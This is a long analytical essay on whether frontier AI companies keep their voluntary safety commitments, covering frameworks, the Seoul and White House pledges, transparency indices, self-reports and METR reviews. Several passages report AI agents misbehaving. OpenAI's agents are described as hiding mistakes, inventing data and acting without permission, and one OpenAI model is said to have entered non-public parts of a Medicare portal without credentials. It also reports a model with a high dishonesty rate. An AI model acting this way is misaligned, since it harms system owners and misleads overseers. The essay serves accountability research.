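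The same policy contains a promise that outsiders can check from publication dates alone: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." The dates don't show whether a report is as candid as the policy says it should be. Outsiders can at least tell Anthropic's promises apart from the goals in its published safety roadmap, because Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments". It also says that it will grade its progress against them in public.

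### How much discretion can a company justify?

Companies have legitimate reasons for writing loosely. In its framework, quoted by METR, Microsoft defends describing thresholds in words because this offers "important flexibility" while the understanding of these risks is still developing. Anthropic argues that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but it concedes in the version history on its website that such decisions had become "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

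Precise rules can also work badly. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, required a round of tests every three months. In a review of the first year, the company reported that it had finished one round three days late and that the extra days had improved the tests. It had found that the short interval pushed staff to test frequently rather than thoroughly, so it changed the interval to six months. The 2023 framework also called for a sixfold safety margin between the models tested and the danger level, but Anthropic's methods could not establish that margin with confidence. The framework also required stronger safeguards once models reached a set level of ability to copy themselves and survive on their own, but the company later decided that this level did not call for them.

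Larkfield could make the same kind of mistake. If its framework set the threshold at a gain of ten percentage points, but the tasks were so easy that both groups completed 95% of them, a dangerous model would pass.

But the three-day delay also shows why precise rules are useful. Anyone can see that Anthropic breached its framework and that the breach was small, and can then argue about whether the excuse was good. If the framework had promised only "regular testing", a three-day delay would not have counted as a breach.

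Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious reason not to promise to stop regardless of what others do. But the argument also suits a company that would rather not stop, so the evidence for using the exception matters a great deal. Version 3.4 partly addresses this by requiring the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to both approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. When Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by such a comparison, and judges the risk from the industry as a whole to be high, the report must also explain what the company knows about its competitors.

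One defence of the frameworks is that they can help a company's own staff plan and learn, even if outsiders cannot check whether the company follows them. Frequent changes of mind may then be healthy. Stelling and colleagues distinguish this use from external accountability and judge that the published texts are better suited to internal experimentation. They do not say which purpose a framework should serve.

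Companies partly settled whether their frameworks count as promises when they signed the Seoul commitments, which made the frameworks part of a promise to governments. Laws now refer to the frameworks too. A company that wants credit for a public promise can't dismiss the document as working notes when someone asks whether it kept the promise.

The science is young, which excuses the missing numbers in many thresholds and the lack of a detailed list of safeguards for abilities that no model has yet. It also largely excuses the 6% for measures against models that deceive or escape, since nobody knows how to guarantee that such measures would work. It is a weaker excuse where a company was previously more specific, as Google DeepMind was in version 2.0 of its framework.

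The state of the science does not excuse the gaps in governance. A company needs no new science to name the person who can stop a launch, appoint an internal auditor, or write "will" where it now says that it "may" notify the authorities. G42, one of the smaller developers, commits to annual external audits of whether it follows its framework.

Uncertainty about the right threshold also doesn't justify keeping the current one secret. Before each test, Larkfield could write down what result would count as crossing the threshold and give the note to an auditor. If the threshold later seemed wrong, the company could overrule it and publish its reasons. Larkfield would keep its discretion, and outsiders could see when it had overruled a threshold.

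## Have the companies done what they promised?

Outsiders have checked whether the companies kept their promises mostly by reading what the companies publish about themselves. The fullest check, which covered the 2023 White House commitments, found public evidence that the companies had done about half of what they promised. Most signatories of the Seoul commitments eventually published the framework they had promised, though one finished it six months late and several never produced one. Watchdog groups have reported that a few companies appear to have broken rules in their own frameworks.

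### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that made the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the text. Applying these to sixteen companies required 480 judgements. Two researchers made each judgement separately, supporting it with a source and a quotation. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team of four settled the rest. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks and news stories.

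The sixteen companies satisfied an average of 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI satisfied the most, with 25 (83%), and Apple the fewest, with four (13%). All sixteen reported what their models can do, which also helps them advertise the models, but none satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

The companies did worst on the security of model weights. The paper's abstract reports an average score of 17%, with eleven companies at zero, including Palantir. In the paper's detailed tables, Palantir gets full marks by default because it doesn't develop frontier models, so the average rises to 23% and ten companies are at zero. Neither treatment is obviously right for a company with few weights to protect.

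Wang and colleagues used three indicators to score the companies' pledge to protect their unreleased weights. One covered the promise of "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". A company earned the point only if it had stated publicly that it restricts access to the weights themselves, not just to code or training data. OpenAI scored 1 because it had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic scored 0 because its framework discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically mention access to the weights.

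Anthropic's zero means that the researchers found no public statement specific enough to earn the point. It doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic could copy the weights, and the company's controls may have been stricter than OpenAI's. Anthropic had never promised to make such a statement. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything about their conduct. Companies also have good reason to keep quiet about security measures, since a thief could use the details. But for each of the three indicators on weight security, at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy it, and Wang and colleagues infer that the others could probably say more without much risk.

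The companies promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in their models. Such a reward only works if outsiders know about it, so a lack of public information is stronger evidence of a broken promise here than it is for promises that can be kept privately. Eight companies scored zero on this promise, most likely because they didn't keep it.

The average on this commitment, 34%, is still too low. The companies promised either to set up a reward scheme for their AI systems or to include those systems in an existing scheme for reporting software bugs. The researchers scored each option as a separate indicator, so a company that did only one got 50%, although it had arguably done everything it promised. By that reading, eight of the sixteen companies kept this commitment in full.

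Some of the scores are too generous. The highest average, 92%, is for labelling AI-made audio and images as such, but many companies got full marks because they made no models that generate either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that worked against it.

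The 53% therefore measures the compliance that the companies had documented, and actual compliance could be higher or lower. Under the five-link test, the White House commitments fail mainly on information, because the White House set up no way to monitor what the companies did. As a simple remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making commitments, each company report what it has done about each one.

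### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledge to publish a framework is easier to check, because the frameworks are public documents and were due by 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. Four companies (01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia) later joined the original sixteen, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials were still adding names three days before the deadline.

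METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* sorts all twenty signatories by whether they had published a framework. With the publication dates added, the position in December 2025 was as follows:

| What the company did | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework before 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published one in early February 2025, in time for the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft |
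| Published one by March 2025 at the latest | Nvidia |
| Published an incomplete draft on the deadline and a full framework in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published a related document that METR does not count | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing that METR could list | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Nine of the original sixteen signatories published a complete framework by the deadline. But nine days after it, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, announced that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the pledge. Although Meta had published a framework by then, the pledge also covered what a framework should contain.

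Whether xAI kept its promise depends on whether a draft counts as a framework. xAI (2025) dated its first draft 10 February, the day of the deadline, and left the thresholds for malicious use to "a future version". A second draft, ten days later, gave the threshold for a virology test as "X%", with 15% as an example. xAI published the full version on 20 August, six months after the deadline.

The other gaps remain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which includes an indicator on the Seoul commitments, found in June 2026 that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework.

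The same indicator also records whether companies have put their frameworks into practice. It lists Anthropic's and Meta's as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic's entry rests on the company's own answer to a questionnaire, and xAI did not return the questionnaire.

### The AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 Index is the fourth from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. FLI's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Existential safety covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

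Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F, each in the domains closest to their expertise. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. FLI averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall grade.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (out of 4.3) | Seoul pledge to publish a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
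| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Kept |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Kept |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Kept |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Kept |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Not kept |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | Never made |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | Kept late |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | Never made |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | Not kept |

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. OpenAI's fall may mean little, because it missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by 0.02. One passage of the Index still gives it a C+. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh. Its F for current harms partly reflects reports that people had used its model Grok to make sexual images of minors. FLI had just added an indicator on serious incidents to that domain, so some of the change may come from the new indicator.

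The experts graded each company against an absolute standard of good practice, not its own commitments, so a low grade isn't evidence of a broken promise. DeepSeek, for example, got an F but had made no promise at Seoul. No company ran a controlled trial on the flagship models in the Index like the one Larkfield ran on L4. That leaves a gap in the evidence about how dangerous these models are, but skipping such a trial breaks a promise only if the company's framework requires one.

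Some indicators also reflect FLI's own priorities. Companies get credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing an FLI-organised statement from October 2025 that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. These are only two of the ten indicators for information sharing, so they can't explain the ranking.

The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, which is the closest it comes to judging whether companies kept their promises. Otherwise it has the same weakness as the study by Wang and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little.

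### Lapses that outsiders caught

A watchdog can look for particular breaches instead of grading everything a company does. The Midas Project does this with Watchtower, a dashboard that records when companies change or violate their safety policies. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group's own account of its main findings, Gallagher describes cases involving xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

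xAI's is the clearest case. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the August 2025 framework's condition for releasing a model: "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK tests how often a model lies. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

xAI published that score itself, in the model card. It argued there that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas open to misuse, and that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant, so the result was no serious concern at present. That might be a reason to have a different rule for coding models, but the framework's rule had no such exception. Gallagher adds that the excuse may get the danger backwards, since a coding model that carries out tasks by itself has more opportunity to escape control than one that only answers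 questions.

AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the companies' safety practices, spotted the breach, and Drew publicised it more widely in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. AI Lab Watch also thought the threshold was a bad one, because MASK has almost nothing to do with misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe. If so, xAI's breach did not make the world much more dangerous. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% on MASK, just inside the limit.

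The case against Google is less certain. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied.

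The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. Outsiders had only the spokesperson's statement as evidence that Google ran the further evaluations before the launch. If it did, it kept its promise to evaluate, even if its first answer was misleading.

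Watchtower's OpenAI case is a dispute over whether the company released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. The Anthropic case includes the company's February 2026 decision to drop its core promise to pause. That decision changed a promise rather than breaking one, and a dashboard that records both changes and breaches can make a company seem to have broken more promises than it has.

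A list of lapses cannot show how often companies break their promises, because nobody lists the promises they keep. It also favours companies that write vaguely or publish little. Outsiders caught xAI because it had committed to a number and then published a worse one. If its framework had required only "acceptable honesty", or its model card had left out the MASK result, outsiders would have had no lapse to record.

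### When keeping a promise costs something

Cases in which a company gave something up to keep a promise are more revealing, because a company that keeps a promise only when it is convenient might have acted the same way without it.

In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security for the model's weights and with filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It added these safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold in its framework, though it had not established that it had.

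The decision to use filters followed Anthropic's framework, even though filters use computing power and sometimes refuse an innocent question from, say, a biology student. Anthropic could have interpreted its test results more conveniently, and outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong. But the company still released the model, so the case shows that it was willing to accept the drawbacks of safeguards but not that it would have given up a launch.

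### Would they have done it anyway?

Suppose that before Larkfield tested L4's filter, its largest customer had refused to buy any model that hired testers could trick in two afternoons. Larkfield's framework required a delay, but its sales department would have required one too, to keep the customer. Outsiders would see that Larkfield kept its promise and delayed for seven weeks, and might wrongly conclude that the promise caused the delay.

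Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul pledge cannot be the reason those documents exist. It probably is the reason five companies published theirs in the days before the Paris summit. xAI's draft is even better evidence of the pledge's effect. A company writing a framework for its own use would have no reason to publish it on 10 February with the thresholds missing, but a company facing a public deadline would. The pledge seems to have got documents published, but it is harder to tell whether it also made anyone's models safer, because publication dates don't show that.

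Companies that made no pledge are a poor comparison group. Of the nine companies in FLI's Index, seven signed at Seoul, and five of those have published a framework. The two that did not sign, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, have no framework, but both are Chinese. Companies in China face binding national rules on AI and have less tradition of voluntary pledges, so these two might not have published a framework even if they had signed. Z.ai, which is also Chinese, signed and has not published one.

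People inside the companies are better placed to say what a promise changed. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes the remark as evidence that self-regulation is failing. It also suggests that the promise mattered, because people who expected to ignore the rule would have felt no pressure to avoid triggering it. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But he was defending the decision to replace the framework, so he had a reason to emphasise its burden.

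In the published version of their study, Wang and colleagues report that the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. This difference does not show that membership makes companies keep their promises.

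The scoring explains only a small part of the gap between members and other companies. Membership alone earns two of the 30 indicators, one on sharing information with other companies and one on belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Without them, members would still average about 73% and the others about 42%.

The Forum may have helped, since it publishes technical reports, partly to support companies in meeting voluntary commitments, and its members can exchange information. But the six were already unusual when they joined. They are large companies at or near the frontier, with staff to write model cards and run security programmes, and the White House commitments suit their businesses better than Adobe's or Salesforce's. A company that already takes these practices seriously is also more likely to join an association that promotes them.

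Companies that signed early also scored higher, averaging 69% for the July 2023 group and 45% for the September group. Six of the seven early signatories are the Forum's members, so this largely repeats the difference between members and non-members. The seventh, Inflection AI, scored 37%, but it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in early 2024, so its score is weak evidence that signing early does little without Forum membership.

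Amazon and Meta could provide a better test because they joined the Forum in May 2024, almost a year after they signed the commitments. If their scores had jumped after that and the scores of similar companies outside the Forum had not, membership would be a plausible cause. Wang and colleagues scored every company only once, at the end of 2024, so the data cannot show whether this happened.

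## Do the companies' own reports hold them to account?

Most of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from the companies that make them. Besides system cards, some companies now publish periodic risk assessments, lists of safety goals, accounts of what went wrong, and answers to an international questionnaire. Outsiders could not get most of this information any other way. But the company nearly always decides what to disclose, when to disclose it, and whether its own performance was good enough.

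### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

xAI's system card included the score that showed the company had broken its own rule, but system cards seldom give readers enough information to check a result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies tend to disclose their tests but often give too little detail for anyone to repeat them. None of the thirteen companies in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't rule out that a model was trained on the answers.

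A card also does little for people who start using a model before the card is published. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one, although it advertised the model as beating its rivals by "meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed to three earlier promises. Google had agreed in the 2023 White House commitments to publish reports on its most powerful new models, including safety test results. It had also agreed to follow the Hiroshima code, which calls for public reporting of what a model can and can't do. It had promised at Seoul to be open about how it carried out its commitments, and to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks, "if at all".

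| Date in 2025 | What Google did or said |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model, labelled "experimental", with no card |
| 2 April | Told reporters that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Explained that the card was missing because the release was experimental |
| 16 April | Published a short card with a brief section on safety tests |
| 28 April | Added detailed test results and mentioned outside testers, without naming them |
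| Late June | Published a longer report |
| 29 August | Named three of the outside testers, and disclosed that a British government institute had received the model only after its release |

Calling the model "experimental" is a poor excuse for the delay. According to TIME, Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users by the time it gave this explanation. Google did deliver some of what it promised. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon", and the detailed results appeared twelve days later.

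In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

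Google's reply is easier to defend than it looks, because none of the three pledges sets a deadline. PauseAI's background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, argues that Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, but a company can assess a risk before deployment and publish the assessment afterwards. PauseAI has a better case on the promise to explain governments' role, since Google did not answer when reporters asked in April whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. But Google could argue that it had promised only to describe its general practice, not to answer questions about each model.

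The parliamentarians seem to have noticed the gap. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their tests. If the pledge had included those terms, anyone could have shown a breach by checking the dates.

Around the time of the protest, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute, as well as with Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that the institute got it only after the release. The institute's findings therefore couldn't have influenced the decision to release the model. Google disclosed this even though it had good reason not to and the parliamentarians had no power to make it answer.

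Google has published its later model cards more promptly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the Gemini 3 Pro card a date of 18 November 2025, the day the model came out. As with Larkfield's L6, it's hard to say whether the bad press caused this, particularly since laws requiring such reports were arriving at about the same time.

Other companies have avoided the problem by deciding that they don't have to publish a card. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in 2025, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". The argument has some basis, since OpenAI's newer reasoning models outperformed GPT-4.1 on many tests, but OpenAI itself decided whether the model counted as frontier. When it released its Deep Research tool that February, it took 22 days to publish the card, as long as Google took.

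### Anthropic's risk reports and roadmap

Companies normally publish a system card when they launch a model, so a model used only internally may never get one. Anthropic's risk reports, which it introduced when it rewrote its framework in February 2026, partly fill this gap. Each report covers every model the public can use, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than the models in earlier reports. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that do large-scale research without human direction.

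Anthropic must describe the dangers it considered, its evidence and its safeguards, then state how much risk remains and why the benefits justify it. It must also review safeguards that changed or lapsed since the previous report, decisions to use risky models internally, and safety goals it missed. Readers can therefore compare one report with the next.

Suppose Larkfield wrote in a spring report that two people must approve any copying of L6's weights, then admitted in the autumn that for three weeks only one person's approval had been needed. This would not be a breach under rules like Anthropic's, because Anthropic commits either to follow the practices its reports describe or to track and report noteworthy departures. Readers can therefore hold a company with such rules to reporting truthfully on its safeguards, but not to keeping them exactly as described.

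Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months, and the information in them can be up to 30 days old. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish.

Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the member of staff in charge of the framework, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards.

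Anthropic also chooses what to black out. It lists legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy as grounds, and says the list is incomplete. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a short reason, though it warns that the reason will often be "very high-level". The listed grounds are reasonable, but they cover much of the information a sceptic would need. If Larkfield wrote that testers got past its filter after a blacked-out number of hours, and that it considered the remaining risk low, a reader would have no basis for agreeing or disagreeing, but could at least see what to ask about.

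The 200 or more employees who receive the full report can compare it with the public version and would notice if the public one were misleading. A heavily redacted report on Anthropic's most capable models also triggers an outside review.

Anthropic grades itself on the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and outsiders can easily check its progress on some of them. One goal in its announcement is to publish a policy roadmap with concrete proposals for regulation, and anyone can see whether that document exists and how concrete it is. Another is to find weaknesses in its own models better than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty program do collectively. Only Anthropic has both sets of results, so outsiders can't check its grade on that goal.

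Anthropic hopes that making its goals public will force it to do work that conflicts with short-term commercial priorities. It says it will "strive to avoid" lowering goals merely because it failed to reach them, and it keeps old roadmaps online. Readers could therefore see that a goal had been lowered, but they would have to guess whether Anthropic lowered it because of something it had learned or because it had given up.

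### OpenAI's incidents and the Medicare portal

OpenAI has begun to publish cases in which its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, did things they should not have. On 16 September 2026 it released six, all from training or testing. They included attempts to hide mistakes, invent data and act without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI also said that the industry had not solved AI control and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. It probably would not have said this if it wanted only good publicity.

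A month later, OpenAI published reports of four more incidents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Outsiders can learn from these reports what kinds of misbehaviour occur, but not how common it is or whether OpenAI has found the worst cases.

The delay can be long even when the victim is a government. OpenAI notified Australia of the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. On 18 June, an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, by making the server run its instructions without an account or password. OpenAI says the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says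 it also wrote files to an internal server, which was still under investigation when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) appeared. Neither side has found evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. According to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account, OpenAI did not know for about two months what its model had done. It found out in mid-August, while reviewing old activity after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It then waited roughly four weeks because it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agency a detailed account. It has since conceded that it should have shared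 its preliminary findings sooner.

Albanese said that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). I think he is right about the four weeks, since an agency can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. The agency was also slow, as it read the email on 11 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on the 22nd. But the two months before that are more worrying for anyone who relies on company reports, because even the most honest company can't disclose an incident it hasn't noticed.

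Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for warning the victim of such a breach, so Albanese could complain that OpenAI had been slow but could not cite a clause from either against it.

### The OECD questionnaire

Under the Hiroshima code, companies report to a third party, which sounds closer to having someone to hold them to account. The OECD's first questionnaire had 39 questions in seven areas, from identifying risks to labelling AI-made content. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten combined those with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Several organisations answered "not applicable" to a number of questions.

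The companies' reports are hard to compare. If Larkfield writes that it "tests models for serious risks before release", and a rival describes the tests for one named model, a reader can't tell which company tests more. Bogen and colleagues think that reporting helps companies learn from each other and examine their own practices, but that public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure they manage risks well.

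Participation has grown. The OECD launched a simpler version in May 2026, and by late November its list held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Some organisations have reported in both years, so there are fewer than 60 participants. They include Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which has reported twice. Of the twelve companies with frameworks on METR's list, six have reported at least once: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, Nvidia and xAI have never reported.

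Some organisations that promised a report have not delivered it. When the new version came out, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it, including Amazon and Mistral. In late November, neither company had a 2026 report on the list, and Amazon's only report was from October 2025.

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, each organisation attests that its own answers are true. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but they do not assess whether the answers are true.

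### Is disclosure rising or falling?

The best measure over time is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Wan and colleagues score developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the latest edition, from December 2025. In that edition, IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last at 14.

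The fall partly reflects changes in the Index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many indicators and made others stricter. It also added four companies, all of which scored poorly. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so their addition accounts for roughly half of the drop.

But some of the decline is real. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, although Google lost only 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The researchers' stricter marking also can't explain why 74% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024 but only 30% did in 2025.

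Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Consistent with this, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the Index all finished in the middle. Much of the Index concerns training data, computing power and economic effects, so a company could lose points while telling the public more about catastrophic risks, as Anthropic arguably has.

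Incident reporting is no better. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, a review of thirteen organisations, found that the leaders had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and the rest had made limited progress. It also found that companies increasingly share information privately, which may help a government that receives it but leaves everyone else with less information.

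### Does publishing amount to answering?

A company that publishes its reasoning before it acts gives outsiders a chance to catch a mistake in time. If Larkfield posted its plan for testing L7, a virologist might notice that the tasks leave out the hardest step in making the pathogen. Larkfield could then fix the test before relying on it. Larkfield presumably doesn't want a useless test, so nobody would need the power to punish it for this to work.

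The argument is sound, but few of these documents arrive early enough for it to apply. A system card comes out with the model at the earliest. Anthropic publishes a risk report after its executives have approved it, so comments can influence only the next decision. The roadmap is more timely, because it describes work that Anthropic has yet to do. OpenAI's announcement about Astra in August 2026 was also more timely, because it came almost four weeks before the release.

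Sceptics object that a company which sets its own goals, grades its own progress and picks its own redactions is not answering to anyone. They are right by Bovens's definition, because a reader of Anthropic's roadmap who thinks a grade is too generous has no right to a reply. The documents can still provide evidence of a company's failures. xAI's own card exposed its breach, and the dates OpenAI disclosed are the main evidence that it warned Australia too late.

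Of the five links, reporting mainly supplies information. It sometimes also supplies a standard, since a company that publicly describes its safeguards gives readers something to compare with its later conduct. Anthropic also says its framework changed its conduct by leading it to build better filters, but that is the company's own assessment. Judgment is left to whoever reads the documents. Only the OECD has a penalty for false reports. It may remove an organisation's name and logo from a web page if the organisation's answers prove inaccurate or it acts against them, but it has not assigned anyone to check for either.

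## Do outside reviewers and rival companies check the claims?

Outside reviewers have checked some of the companies' safety claims and found mistakes. But the company under review usually invites the reviewer, decides what the reviewer can see, and chooses what to do about the findings. Rivals rarely test each other's models, and the companies' industry association has published no procedure for disciplining a member.

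People sometimes call all of this peer review, although METR, the most active outside reviewer, makes no frontier models and so isn't a peer of the companies in Grant and Keohane's sense. The main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | Internal documents and answers to questions | METR writes; Anthropic can redact or veto | Anthropic decides |
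| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Each company decides whether to take part | METR takes no fee | Best internal models and confidential information | METR, but companies can withhold their own information | Each company decides |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | METR takes no fee but accepts free use of OpenAI's models | Transcripts, messages and interviews | METR writes; OpenAI can redact | OpenAI decides |
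| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other, 2025 | The two companies | Each does its own testing | Public models with some safeguards relaxed | Each tester publishes its own results | The model's maker decides |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody; it doesn't review members | Members fund the Forum | None required | Not applicable | No published penalty |
| White House accord, 2026 | Each company | The company | Not specified | Not specified; auditors report to a board committee | The board committee must see that problems get fixed |

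### An answer that Anthropic miscounted

METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk assessments in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the same risk in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found the evidence generally clear, though it asked for more analysis in places.

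METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) was much more critical. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of its tests had become too easy to settle the matter, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

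The lowest answer respondents could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. The survey therefore couldn't show that the risk was very low, even if everyone answered honestly and judged the model correctly.

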